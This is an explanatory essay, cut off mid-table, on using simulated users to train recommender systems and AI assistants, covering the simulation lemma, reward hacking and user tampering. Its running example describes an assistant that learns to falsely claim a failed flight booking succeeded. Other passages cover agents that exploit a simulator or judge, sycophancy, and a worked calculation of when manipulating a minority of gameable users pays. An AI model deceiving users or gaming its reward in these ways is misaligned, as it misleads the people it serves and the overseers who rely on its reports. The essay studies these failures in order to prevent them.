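# Training AI assistants against simulated users: lessons from recommender simulation

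## Simulated users in recommendation and in assistant training

A user simulator is a program that stands in for the people who use a piece of software. It responds to what the software shows or writes with, for example, a click, a purchase, a message or a rating. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used such programs to train and test recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, products or posts each person sees. Developers of AI assistants now do much the same, with one language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT) playing the human while another learns to help. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as common in testing assistants and increasingly common in training them.

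The recommender work is relevant to training assistants with simulated users because both raise the same doubts. A system may learn tricks that work only on simulated users. The designers may have predetermined the result by making their simulated users easy to influence. If training in simulation does produce a manipulative strategy, researchers still need to find out whether it would work on people.

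### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, shifting it toward actions that brought more reward, a number it receives after each action. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard formulation, in which the system observes a state at each step, takes an action and receives a reward, and a transition function determines the next state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present step and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

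Their application was product search on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The state is a customer and a search request, and the action is a setting of the ranking formula, which determines the page of products shown. The customer then buys something, turns the page or leaves, and the search engine receives a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The customer's response therefore determines both the reward and the next state. Because the return adds up rewards over many steps, training can favor a page that leads to no purchase now but keeps the customer browsing, or one that changes what the customer will want later.

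Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, put conversation into the same terms. The action is the assistant's whole reply, and the user is the transition function, because the user's reaction determines what the assistant sees next. Each simulated user has a goal, for example to have a text rewritten more concisely, which the simulator receives and the assistant does not. After at most five exchanges, two further language models read the conversation, score it from 0 to 10, and the average becomes the reward. In the notation of Phan and colleagues, one round is

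yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ),  xₜ₊₁ ~ u(· | c, Hₜ, yₜ)

where Hₜ is the conversation so far, π the assistant's policy, yₜ its reply, u the simulator, c the task and xₜ₊₁ the user's next message. Training changes π and leaves u fixed. The reward that training raises is therefore an average over conversations with u, and it is an average over conversations with people only so far as u responds as people would.

### Why developers simulate users

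Reinforcement learning needs many trials, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that each trial with a real user takes up that person's time. Shi and colleagues write that learning on a live service also costs money, involves waits of days to months, and gives a bad experience to customers who meet a half-trained policy. Suh and colleagues note that simulation also spares people the risks of talking to an undertrained assistant. In *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini of the travel site Booking.com justify simulation mainly by how fast it lets developers try out changes.

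Records of past use cost even less, but they cover only what the old system did. Mladenov and Hsu (2019) observe in *RecSim* that such datasets do not easily support predictions about policies very different from the one in use when the data were collected, partly because they omit many of the things that influenced users' choices. A simulator can predict what a user would have done under any policy, but the accuracy of its predictions depends on how the developers built it.

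### Four kinds of simulator

**Hand-written simulators** follow rules that their designers specify. RecSim, which Google released in September 2019, is a kit for writing them. A developer sets one distribution from which the program draws users, with their interests, satisfaction and time budgets, and another for the items. The developer also specifies a choice model, which determines what a user picks from a list, and a transition model, which determines how the user's interests and satisfaction change after consuming an item. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) present the freedom to vary these assumptions as the point of the platform. So any preference shift in such a simulation, meaning a change in users' wants that the system itself causes, follows a rule that somebody wrote.

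Mladenov and Hsu say that RecSim was not meant to reproduce all user behavior faithfully. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes its user and item models as too simple, and adds that without data behind them a developer can hardly choose the right distributions. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) offers a good reply, arguing that modeling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and that deliberately artificial users can still expose the extremes of a recommender's behavior. This argument supports using simulation to probe a recommender, but not to forecast how it will behave with real users. By April 2021, in *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG*, Mladenov and Hsu were themselves calling the gap between simulation and real applications increasingly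 important to address.

**Learned simulators** take their behavior from logs. Virtual Taobao, from May 2018, predates RecSim and drew on hundreds of millions of customer records. Shi and colleagues first trained one network to generate customers and their requests in realistic proportions. They then trained a model of customer behavior against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish simulated interactions from recorded ones, and rewarded the customer model when its interactions passed as real. Policies trained in this simulator raised sales on the actual site. But the team also found that the simulator matched the real shop best when the new policy resembled the old one, and that a powerful learning algorithm could easily do well in the virtual shop and badly in the real one. This limits the simulator's usefulness, because a policy that resembles the old one offers little improvement.

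**Role-playing simulators** need no data about users, because the developer prompts an existing language model to act as one. Lin and Tomlin's *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (2025) describes the usual prompt, which gives the model a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes for another size, and a manner, such as being concise. In 2024, the benchmark τ-bench used such simulated customers to test customer-service agents. Suh and colleagues call role-play the dominant way of simulating users when training assistants. Its weakness is that developers train language models to be helpful, so a model playing a patient tends to volunteer every relevant symptom to the doctor.

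**Fine-tuned simulators** are language models trained further on what real users wrote, which makes them the conversational counterpart of Virtual Taobao. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (October 2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues trained a model to predict the human's side of about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. The model receives a one-line summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, and learns to produce either the user's next message or a signal that the user has left. A conversation with K user turns gives K + 1 training examples, the last of which teaches the model when to stop.

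Work in 2026 has tried other ways to train simulators. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the simulator when a judge model cannot tell its message from the real user's, much as the discriminator did for Virtual Taobao. Phan and colleagues, at Meta, add people's own reports of why they sent each message, then train for 13 behaviors found in real conversations, including changing the requirements midway and refusing to clarify. Designers must again decide which behaviors to include and how often they should occur. The WildChat release that Suh and colleagues used for training records how people responded to two families of OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, so a simulator built on it has to extrapolate when an assistant behaves in ways that those models did not.

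### Catalogs and open-ended language

| | Recommender | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A ranked list of existing items | A reply in free text, sometimes with calls to other software |
| User state | Interests, satisfaction, current request | Goal, beliefs, patience, what the user has revealed so far |
| Response | Click, purchase, next page, departure | Next message or end of the conversation |
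| Reward | Usually the response itself, as a count | A user's rating, a judge's score, or a check that the task is done |

A recommender can have an enormous number of options (Taobao's engine ranks billions of products), but it can only select, order and withhold items in its catalog. An assistant can write anything, including flattery, promises and false statements about its own work. No designer could write out in advance how a user would respond to every possible sentence, so simulators for assistants are almost always language models, whose responses to odd or misleading replies nobody specified.

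The rewards also differ. A purchase is an action a customer takes while shopping, a rating is a user's report on the service, and a judge's score is a third party's opinion of it. All three are proxies for whether the service helped the person, and they fail in different ways. A shopper can regret a purchase, and a traveler can rate a conversation before finding out whether its advice was sound.

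### The simulator and the judge

In Virtual Taobao, the simulated customer both responds and determines the reward by buying. In assistant training, the simulator usually writes only the user's turns, and the conversation is scored by another language model or, as Lin and Tomlin mention for programming tasks, by a test of whether the finished code is correct. A policy can exploit either the simulator or the scorer, and two studies from 2026 separate these fairly clearly.

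*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) concerns the reward model, a network that scores replies by how much people would prefer them. The policy played a counselor, the language model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash played the patient, and the reward model's scores served as the reward. The policy learned to score well by using fixed patterns, such as stacking several questions in one reply or offering a menu of options. It had learned the same patterns when trained without a simulated patient, on single replies to recorded conversations. The problem therefore came from the reward model, and adding a simulated patient did not fix it.

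In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), customer-service agents earned reward according to whether the records in a database ended up in the correct state, so they had no judge to exploit. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, in one run at a low temperature (a setting that makes a model's wording predictable) and in another at a high one. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward, and earned it sooner. When the team tested that agent on retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score rose until roughly step 600 to 700 of training and then fell sharply, while its score with the original customer stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied customer showed no such fall and eventually overtook it. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as "user-simulator hacking", in which the agent learns phrasings that draw extra hints or favorable answers from one particular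 model. That is plausible, but an agent that had merely grown used to one customer's style would produce a similar curve, and both customers in the test were language models.

Some developers are now merging the roles of simulated user and judge again. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, fine-tuned at Google, that writes a private assessment of the assistant, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each new message. Training with those ratings as the reward worked as well as training with a separate judge and took less than half the computation. But the ratings are weakly supported, because WildChat does not record what its users privately thought. The team had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer those thoughts from the conversations, and trained the simulator on the inferences. When one model plays both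 roles, a single mistake about users can distort both the conversation and its score, with no independent judge to detect it.

### Simulator error, assumed weakness and real weakness

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight, gets an error from the booking system, and tells a simulated user that the flight is booked. The user says thanks and gives a thumbs-up, which counts as reward. After enough rounds, the assistant regularly makes this false claim when a booking fails. We would need to know why the simulated user was satisfied to infer anything about real travelers from this.

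It may be a *simulator error*. The designers wanted a normal traveler, but a role-playing model has no inbox, so it can't notice that a confirmation never arrived, and nothing in its prompt leads it to ask for a booking reference. If real travelers would ask, and would rate the assistant lower, then the reward came from a gap in the simulator. This is simulator exploitation in the strict sense, meaning that the assistant gains reward through responses that real users would not give. Lin and Tomlin expect reinforcement learning, at sufficient scale, to find any such gap that increases reward.

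It may instead be an *assumed weakness*. The designers wrote a user who takes the assistant's word and rates the conversation on the spot, perhaps to see how training turns out with a gameable user, one who can be led to give positive feedback by harmful means. The simulator then works as intended. The experiment shows that the assistant learns to make the false claim when trusting users reward it. The designers chose the share of travelers who are that trusting, so the result is not evidence of how common such travelers are in reality.

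It may instead be a *real weakness*, one that human users share. Some people give a thumbs-up and close the window before any confirmation is due, so the false claim earns reward from them too. A more faithful simulator would not help here, because it would reproduce the misplaced thumbs-up more accurately.

The conversation, the reward and the training curve could be identical in all three cases. The prompt shows whether the designers made the simulated user trusting on purpose, but only evidence about people can show whether they share that trust. Testing the trained assistant on a second simulator, as Suh and colleagues do, can expose a trick that depends on one model's quirks. A trick that works on both simulators may still fail on people, because both role-playing models may lack the inbox that a real traveler has. The three cases can also overlap. Designers may assume a weakness that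 some travelers do have, and the question is then how many have it and how often it appears.

The remedy differs in each case. For a simulator error it is a better simulator, and for an assumed weakness it is a range of assumptions instead of one. For a real weakness, it is a different reward. If the reward is based on the airline's database, the false claim is not rewarded, however trusting the user is, but for advice, tutoring or counseling there is seldom a database to check.

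## What theory predicts when a policy is optimized against a model of its users

In theory, simulator error and influence on users are separate problems, because the influence would remain even if the simulator were perfect.

### How prediction errors add up

The basic result about wrong predictions is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. It limits how far a policy's return with simulated users can differ from its return with real ones. Write V(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π with real users and V̂(π) for its return in the simulator. Suppose that in every situation, and whatever the policy does, the simulator's prediction of the user's response is off by at most e in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to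 the same event, so a simulator that expects 62% of users to accept an answer that 60% would accept is off by 0.02. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, then

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ γ · e · Rmax / (1 − γ)²

The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) starts with how a single wrong prediction affects the expected future return. Rewards of at most Rmax per step, discounted by γ, add up to at most Rmax/(1 − γ). Shifting a probability of e from one continuation to another therefore changes the expected future return by at most e · Rmax/(1 − γ). That return starts one step later, so it is discounted by another factor of γ. The same error can occur at every step, and the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying these three factors gives the bound.

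With γ = 0.9, e = 0.02 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 1.8, and the largest possible return is 10. So even if a simulator is never wrong by more than two percentage points, its estimate of a policy's return can be off by 18% of that maximum.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the classic formula somewhat overstates the possible error. The formula counts another 2% of probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. The paper instead tracks the overlap between the real and simulated distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − e of its size at each step, and obtains a bound of about 1.53 for the same numbers. No general bound can be lower, because a simple case reaches this one. In that case, the simulated user stays forever and yields a reward of 1 at each step, while the real user is identical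 except for a 2% chance of leaving for good after each step. The simulated return is 10, and the real return is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or about 8.47.

The classic bound grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), so it is much looser for long interactions. At γ = 0.99 it gives 198 on a scale that ends at 100, which is uninformative, and the bound of Lobel and Parr gives about 66. Short conversations allow a much tighter bound. By the same overlap argument, five simulated replies that are each off by at most 0.02 produce conversations that overlap with real ones by at least 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If the judge is sound, the average score it gives them on a scale from 0 to 10 is then wrong by at most about one point. If the simulated user also supplies the reward, such as a rating, an error of up to 0.02 in the reward at each step adds at most 0.02/(1 − γ) to the total error, or 0.2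 in the running example.

Two people with the same request rarely word it identically, so when the lemma is applied to free text, real and simulated messages can differ in total variation by almost 1, and the bound then exceeds the whole scale. The bound becomes informative only if messages with the same consequences are grouped into one response, such as accepting the answer, objecting, asking for proof or leaving. Dann and colleagues give the related example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that omits the static copies the room poorly but is still perfect for training, because the static doesn't affect any reward. By this standard, simulated users may not need to make real users' spelling mistakes, but it may do a lot of harm if they fail to ask for a booking reference.

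Good prediction of recorded messages doesn't guarantee a small e either. Fine-tuned simulators usually learn by minimizing log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what the user wrote. Let K be the amount by which a simulator's average log loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. Dann and colleagues connect the two measures with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation to √(K/2). To guarantee e = 0.02, K would have to fall to 0.0008. Nobody can compute K for a simulated user, because nobody knows the lowest log loss achievable on human messages.

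### Why optimization selects flattering errors

The lemma holds for every policy, whether a developer chose it in advance or found it by optimization. But optimization affects where the error falls within the range the lemma allows. Suppose 1,000 strategies would do equally well with real users, and a simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The simulator's scores are right on average, but it overrates the top-scoring strategy by an average of about 3.2 standard deviations, because the scores differ only in their errors and the highest score has the largest upward error. With ten strategies the average overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations, and with a million it is about 4.9.

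Real strategies differ in quality, so the search can still find a better one. If true quality varies across the 1,000 strategies as much as the errors do, the strategy that scores highest in simulation is on average about 2.3 standard deviations better than the typical one, and its simulated score is too high by the same amount. The developer therefore gets a real improvement but expects one twice as large. Running more simulated conversations per strategy does not reduce the errors that come from how the simulated user behaves, because every run repeats them. In practice, similar strategies share errors, and training changes a policy gradually instead of drawing policies at random, so the example shows the direction of the bias but not its size for any actual assistant.

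The lemma also requires a limit on the error in every situation, whereas developers usually measure the average error on recorded conversations. Dann and colleagues warn that a model with 99% average accuracy can fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. Suppose confident false claims make up 0.1% of the replies in a log, and the simulator is off by 0.4 in predicting how users react to them but accurate everywhere else. Its average error on the log is 0.0004. If training leads the assistant to make such claims in half of its replies, the average error in its own conversations is 0.2, or 500 times as large.

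The guarantees that Dann and colleagues prove therefore depend on a coverage constant, which limits how much more often a situation may arise under a new policy than in the recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma with the same implication, in which the bound adds the simulator's error on the collected data to the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues observed that Virtual Taobao matched the real shop best for policies close to the old one.

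Developers ultimately care about how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice the error in value, since the simulator can underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one that training selects. In the running example, the shortfall is at most about 3 points out of 10. This bound holds only if the limit of 0.02 applies to everything the trained policy does.

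### Pessimism and adversarial simulator training

One remedy is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator may be unreliable. Developers can train several simulators on the same records and treat differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty, or penalize unusual actions directly, as Shi and colleagues did in Virtual Taobao.

The derivation of the lemma also shows how large a penalty must be to be safe. An error of e at one step changes the return by at most γ · e · Rmax/(1 − γ). If the penalty is at least this large at every step, the penalized return in the simulator cannot exceed the return with real users. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the penalty is nine times the error, or 0.18 for an error of 0.02. Once the error reaches about 0.11, the penalty cancels the largest possible reward for a step, so the policy gains little by going where the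 simulator is that inaccurate.

This protection keeps the policy close to past behavior even where a new approach would have served users better, and it doesn't make the simulator more accurate. Disagreement between simulators also doesn't reveal errors they share, such as the role-playing travelers' missing inbox.

Dann and colleagues instead change the goal of simulator training. A simulator normally learns to predict recorded responses well on average. In their minimax formulation, the designer looks for the simulator M̂ whose worst error across all policies is smallest:

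min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π) − V̂(π)|

Finding the worst policy exactly would take too much computation, so the method approximates it in a loop. A critic network learns to distinguish real responses from simulated ones, which provides an estimate of the simulator's error in each situation. A sampling policy then learns to reach situations where this estimate is large, because it is rewarded according to the estimate. The policy acts in the real environment, the simulator learns from the resulting data, and the loop repeats. With this reward alone, the policy would also seek out errors of no practical importance, such as errors in predicting how a robot tumbles after it has fallen, so the implementation adds some reward for doing the task.

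On five control tasks, this method cut prediction error in the hard-to-model regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2, although on one, a pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. In a more demanding test, the team trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators, and these policies came close to the best possible return in the target environment on all four tasks. Policies from a conventionally trained simulator failed on three. This is a strong result, but the target environment, which stood in for the real one, was itself a physics program, and no test involved users or language models.

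Using the method with people would be riskier than using it with a pendulum, because the sampling policy must try out on real users the behavior that the simulator predicts least accurately. For an assistant, this could include false or manipulative replies. The method also adds a reinforcement learning problem to each round of simulator training, but Dann and colleagues consider the extra computation worthwhile where real-world samples are scarce.

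### Influence under a perfect simulator

If this method succeeded completely, e would be 0, and every policy would earn exactly as much with real users as it did in simulation. But if a system can change what real users want, it can change what these simulated users want in the same way, and a policy that earns more by doing so in training will also earn more by doing so with real users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this incentive to its source with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show the causal links among a system's decisions, surroundings and rewards. At time t, the recommender takes an action Aₜ, which affects the next state Sₜ₊₁, a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations. The reward Rₜ depends on that record. Because users with identical records can have different interests,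 the diagram also includes a variable θₜ for the user's actual interests, which the system never observes. For example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends appear in the photos. Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, but the system can't tell this from their records.

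Once θ is in the diagram, an action can lead to reward in two ways:

Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

Along the upper path, the system shows something the user already likes, and the user clicks. Along the lower path, the system changes what the user likes, and more clicks follow later. The arrows show only that such an effect is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when the system can change θ in a way that would raise its expected reward. A policy "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, it acts differently from the policy the same training would have produced if actions had no effect on later interests. In their simulation, a standard learning algorithm found such a policy.

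The designer of a simulator can fix the users' interests and train the policy again, which nobody can do with real people. A difference between the two policies would show that influence on users affected what the system learned. It would not show harm, because the definition of exploiting user tampering is very broad. The definition also covers a music service that introduces listeners to jazz because they will enjoy it for years.

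Remedies for reward tampering do not carry over easily to user tampering. In reward tampering, a system changes how its own reward function evaluates outcomes, whereas in user tampering it leaves the function as designed and changes the user whose clicks are rewarded. Several remedies for reward tampering assume that the state carries no information about the hidden variable, which here is the user's interests. A recommender cannot satisfy this assumption, because it learns about those interests from clicks. Another remedy would score recommendations by a model of the user's interests made at the outset. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a system would keep neglecting a user who later became interested in politics on their own.

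That objection raises the question of which version of a person should judge the outcome, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) address in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward function depends on the user's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as they arrive, the total is −100 after the first exposure, zero after the second and positive from the third onward. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who would want the system never to do this, and the converted Bob, who would want it always to. Measuring Bob can't settle which standard should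 count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step, as they are at that step | Rewards turning users into people who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The user as they are at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence that ends in approval can pay |
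| Initial reward | The user as they were at the start | Can lock in old wishes, or lead people to outcomes that they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but only under policies that leave the course of their preferences unchanged | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
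| Myopic reward | The user now, with no credit for later rewards | Leaves influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose, and can still lead the user away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |

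Recommenders that count each click as it happens are closest to the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard way of training language models on human feedback to the final-reward objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it. They see sycophancy as a natural consequence.

Training an assistant on simulated conversations with a fixed judge looks more like the initial-reward objective. One of their examples is a therapy chatbot trained on that objective, using a model of what its client Charlie wanted at the outset. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may learn to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. So a judge that the assistant cannot sway solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to decide whose standards the judge applies.

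Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples to show that each objective can fail, and they claim no more than that. The examples don't show how often such failures would happen. The definition of influence also relies on a comparison with a system that does nothing, and it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for an assistant whose user has asked for advice.

### What a shorter horizon removes

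An obvious response is to shorten the horizon, so that training gives an action credit only for rewards that follow soon after it. This also limits how much simulator errors can add up. A shorter horizon discourages influence that lowers reward at first and raises it later, as in Bob's case.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of that case for a setting with two possible reward functions and one irreversible influencing action. If the long-run average reward is higher after the influence than it could be without it, influence is optimal under the real-time objective once the horizon is long enough. This is because the system loses reward once and gains it at every later step. The incentive disappears if the horizon ends before the gains exceed the loss, and if the horizon is shorter than the manipulation, the system can't complete it during training.

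Influence that is rewarded immediately, however, requires no foresight. Clickbait attracts attention now and erodes trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only the next step will choose it every time, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Flattery from an assistant resembles clickbait because the thumbs-up can arrive in the same conversation, and falsely claiming that a flight is booked requires no foresight either. A very short horizon would also discourage useful behavior such as asking a clarifying question, which uses a turn now and helps only later.

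Designers who want a shortsighted system may not get one. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study what happens when an algorithm's behavior changes the data it later receives. A news recommender trained to predict clicks can cause such a shift by driving away readers who are hard to predict, or by making the remaining readers more predictable. They describe an incentive to cause a shift as present if doing so would improve performance, and as hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive were absent. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

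In one very small test of this, a program played the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self while aiming only for immediate reward. Defecting increases the immediate reward but reduces later ones, so such a program should defect. Basic learning algorithms generally did, although Q-learning, a common method, sometimes did not. Adding population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best, could change the behavior completely. Each copy still aimed only for immediate reward, but the copies were compared after many steps, which favored those whose earlier actions had increased their later rewards.

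In a toy news recommender, population-based training also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed the toy users to have interests that could change, so the result is about training methods, not how easily real readers' interests change. They also tried rotating the copies among separate environments, so that no copy could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tasks but not in the recommender.

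A developer of assistants could unintentionally set up the same kind of selection. Suppose a company trains each version of its assistant on single replies, then keeps whichever version brings the most users back after a month. That choice rewards effects that take a month to appear, even though the training does not.

### When it pays to target a minority

In the examples so far, a system either influences its users or does not. A conversational assistant can also treat people differently according to what they write. Let p be the share of users who are gameable, G the average reward gained by manipulating one of them, and L the average reward lost by trying it on anyone else, who might object or give a thumbs-down. Manipulating everyone changes the average reward per user by pG − (1 − p)L, so it raises the average reward only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L. With p = 0.02 and G = L, the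 gain is 0.02G and the loss is 0.98G. With the same p, manipulating everyone would raise the average reward only if G were more than 49 times L. This calculation assumes that the assistant treats everyone the same, so it doesn't show that a small gameable minority poses little danger.

That conclusion depends on the policy being unable to tell users apart. Suppose instead that it manipulates a share t of the gameable users and, by mistake, a share f of the others. The average gain is then

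ptG − (1 − p)fL

With p = 0.02, G = L and t = 0.9, this is positive whenever f is below 0.018/0.98, or about 1.8%. Among 10,000 users, the policy would manipulate 180 of the 200 who are gameable, and it would break even if it made 180 mistakes among the other 9,800. At f = 1% it makes 98 mistakes and has a net gain of 82G, while at f = 3% it makes 294 mistakes and has a net loss of 114G.

By the same reasoning, manipulating a particular user raises expected reward when q > L/(G + L), where q is the probability that the user is gameable given everything they have written so far. If G = L, the user only has to be more likely gameable than not. The share p affects only how much evidence the policy needs to reach that threshold. With G = L and p at 2%, as in one training experiment with simulated users, the policy must be at least 49 times as likely to single out a gameable user as any other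 user. At 0.2%, it must be about 500 times as likely. Making gameable users rarer makes them harder to target, but a policy with good enough cues still gains by manipulating them.

Training will not necessarily find the policy with the higher reward. Even with no mistakes, targeting in this example adds only 0.018G to the average reward per user, and random variation between conversations can easily hide a difference this small. Krueger and colleagues note more generally that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance.

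A simulator is a poor source for most of the formula's inputs. The simulator's designers, or the data they used, determine p. The values of t and f depend on how clearly gameable users reveal themselves, and simulated users may do so much more clearly than people. If the prompt leads every gameable simulated user to mention the same weakness in the opening message, a policy can bring f close to zero in simulation and still misfire constantly in use. G and L depend on how real people react when an assistant flatters or misleads them. Estimating the error e in the simulation lemma also requires conversations between people and the trained policy, since old logs may contain almost nothing like them. A small study can miss gameable users altogether if they are rare. If 2% of people are gameable, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and it takes about 150 participants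 to bring that chance below 5%.

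## Recommender simulations in which preference change is assumed

Whether a recommender benefits from influencing users depends on how easily their preferences change. In a hand-written simulator, researchers set this themselves, then train a recommender on the simulated users and examine the resulting policy. According to *T-RECS* (2021), most researchers who simulated the social effects of recommenders had to build their own simulator.

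*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites two early studies of this kind, by Chaney and colleagues (2018) and Jiang and colleagues (2019), as evidence that even a recommender with no long-term goal can influence users in undesirable ways. Both studies concern feedback loops, in which a recommender learns from choices that its earlier recommendations influenced. Both used hand-crafted models of user behavior, so their results depend on those models as well as on the recommender.

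### Chocolate and kale

RecSim, Google's kit for writing simulators, includes an environment in which recommendations change users' satisfaction. Every item has a "kaleness" k between 0 and 1. Items near 0, nicknamed chocolate, attract a lot of engagement but leave people less satisfied over time. Items near 1, nicknamed kale, attract less engagement and raise satisfaction. As RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019) explains, the simulator keeps a running balance n of what the user has consumed and updates it after each item:

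nₜ₊₁ = βnₜ + 2(k − ½) + noise

Each simulated user has a running balance, n, of the items they have consumed. Pure kale adds 1 to the balance and pure chocolate subtracts 1, and a forgetting factor β, which is below 1, makes older items count for less. Satisfaction is 1/(1 + e^(−τn)), which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when n is 0. The sensitivity τ determines how strongly satisfaction responds to the balance. Engagement, such as watch time, rises with satisfaction and falls with an item's kaleness. The recommender receives only a noisy reading of satisfaction. When a list holds one pure item of each kind, the simulated user picks the chocolate about 73% of the time.

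As a simplified example, suppose that β = 0.9, τ = 0.2, there is no noise, and an item's expected engagement is the user's satisfaction times 10 for chocolate or 6 for kale. A new user with n = 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, so expected engagement is 5 for chocolate and 3 for kale. A myopic policy, which counts only the immediate reward, therefore serves chocolate. If it keeps doing so, n falls toward −10, satisfaction falls to 0.12, and engagement falls to 1.2 per item. If a policy serves only kale, satisfaction rises to 0.88 and engagement to 5.3 per item. A policy with a long horizon should therefore serve almost only kale.

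With τ = 0.02, the conclusion reverses. Satisfaction hardly responds to diet, so in the long run chocolate alone earns 4.5 per item and kale alone earns 3.3. The ranking changes at a τ of about 0.051, and the simulation does not show whether real viewers are above or below that value.

Even when recommending kale is the better choice, a learning algorithm may not discover this. In the example with τ = 0.2, one chocolate item lowers a new user's satisfaction only from 0.50 to 0.45, and random variation in engagement easily hides the difference. Ie and colleagues address this by making the policy repeat each choice for several steps, so that the effects become large enough to detect. In simulation, this produced policies almost as good as those trained with satisfaction fully visible.

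Another RecSim environment lets users' interests change. Each user has an interest in each topic between −1 and 1, and consuming an item can shift the interest in its topic. In one of Ie and colleagues' rules, the size of this shift is proportional to |I|(1 − |I|), where I is the current interest. Under this rule, users who are indifferent to a topic, or already at either extreme, never change their interest in it. Some topics have better items on average, and better items use up less of the user's time budget, so a user who comes to like those topics stays longer. Policies trained with reinforcement learning moved users from low-quality topics to high-quality ones and earned more engagement than myopic policies.

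This would probably count as exploiting user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's broad definition, as would introducing listeners to jazz, yet it looks like good service. The designers had linked higher quality to longer sessions, so the most profitable influence was also an improvement.

Ie and colleagues offer RecSim's environments as controlled settings for comparing algorithms and do not expect anyone to deploy the policies learned in them. Such settings are only as good as their rules. In the tutorial, for example, the text adds the term 2(k − ½) but the sample code subtracts it, so kale lowers satisfaction in the code as printed. *T-RECS* recommends shared, well-tested code partly because custom-built simulations are prone to errors, but this error is in a shared tutorial.

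### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a political setting for the experiment that accompanies their causal analysis. A recommender offers a user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns 1 for each click. Each user has a probability of clicking for each source. The training population had five members:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
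|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
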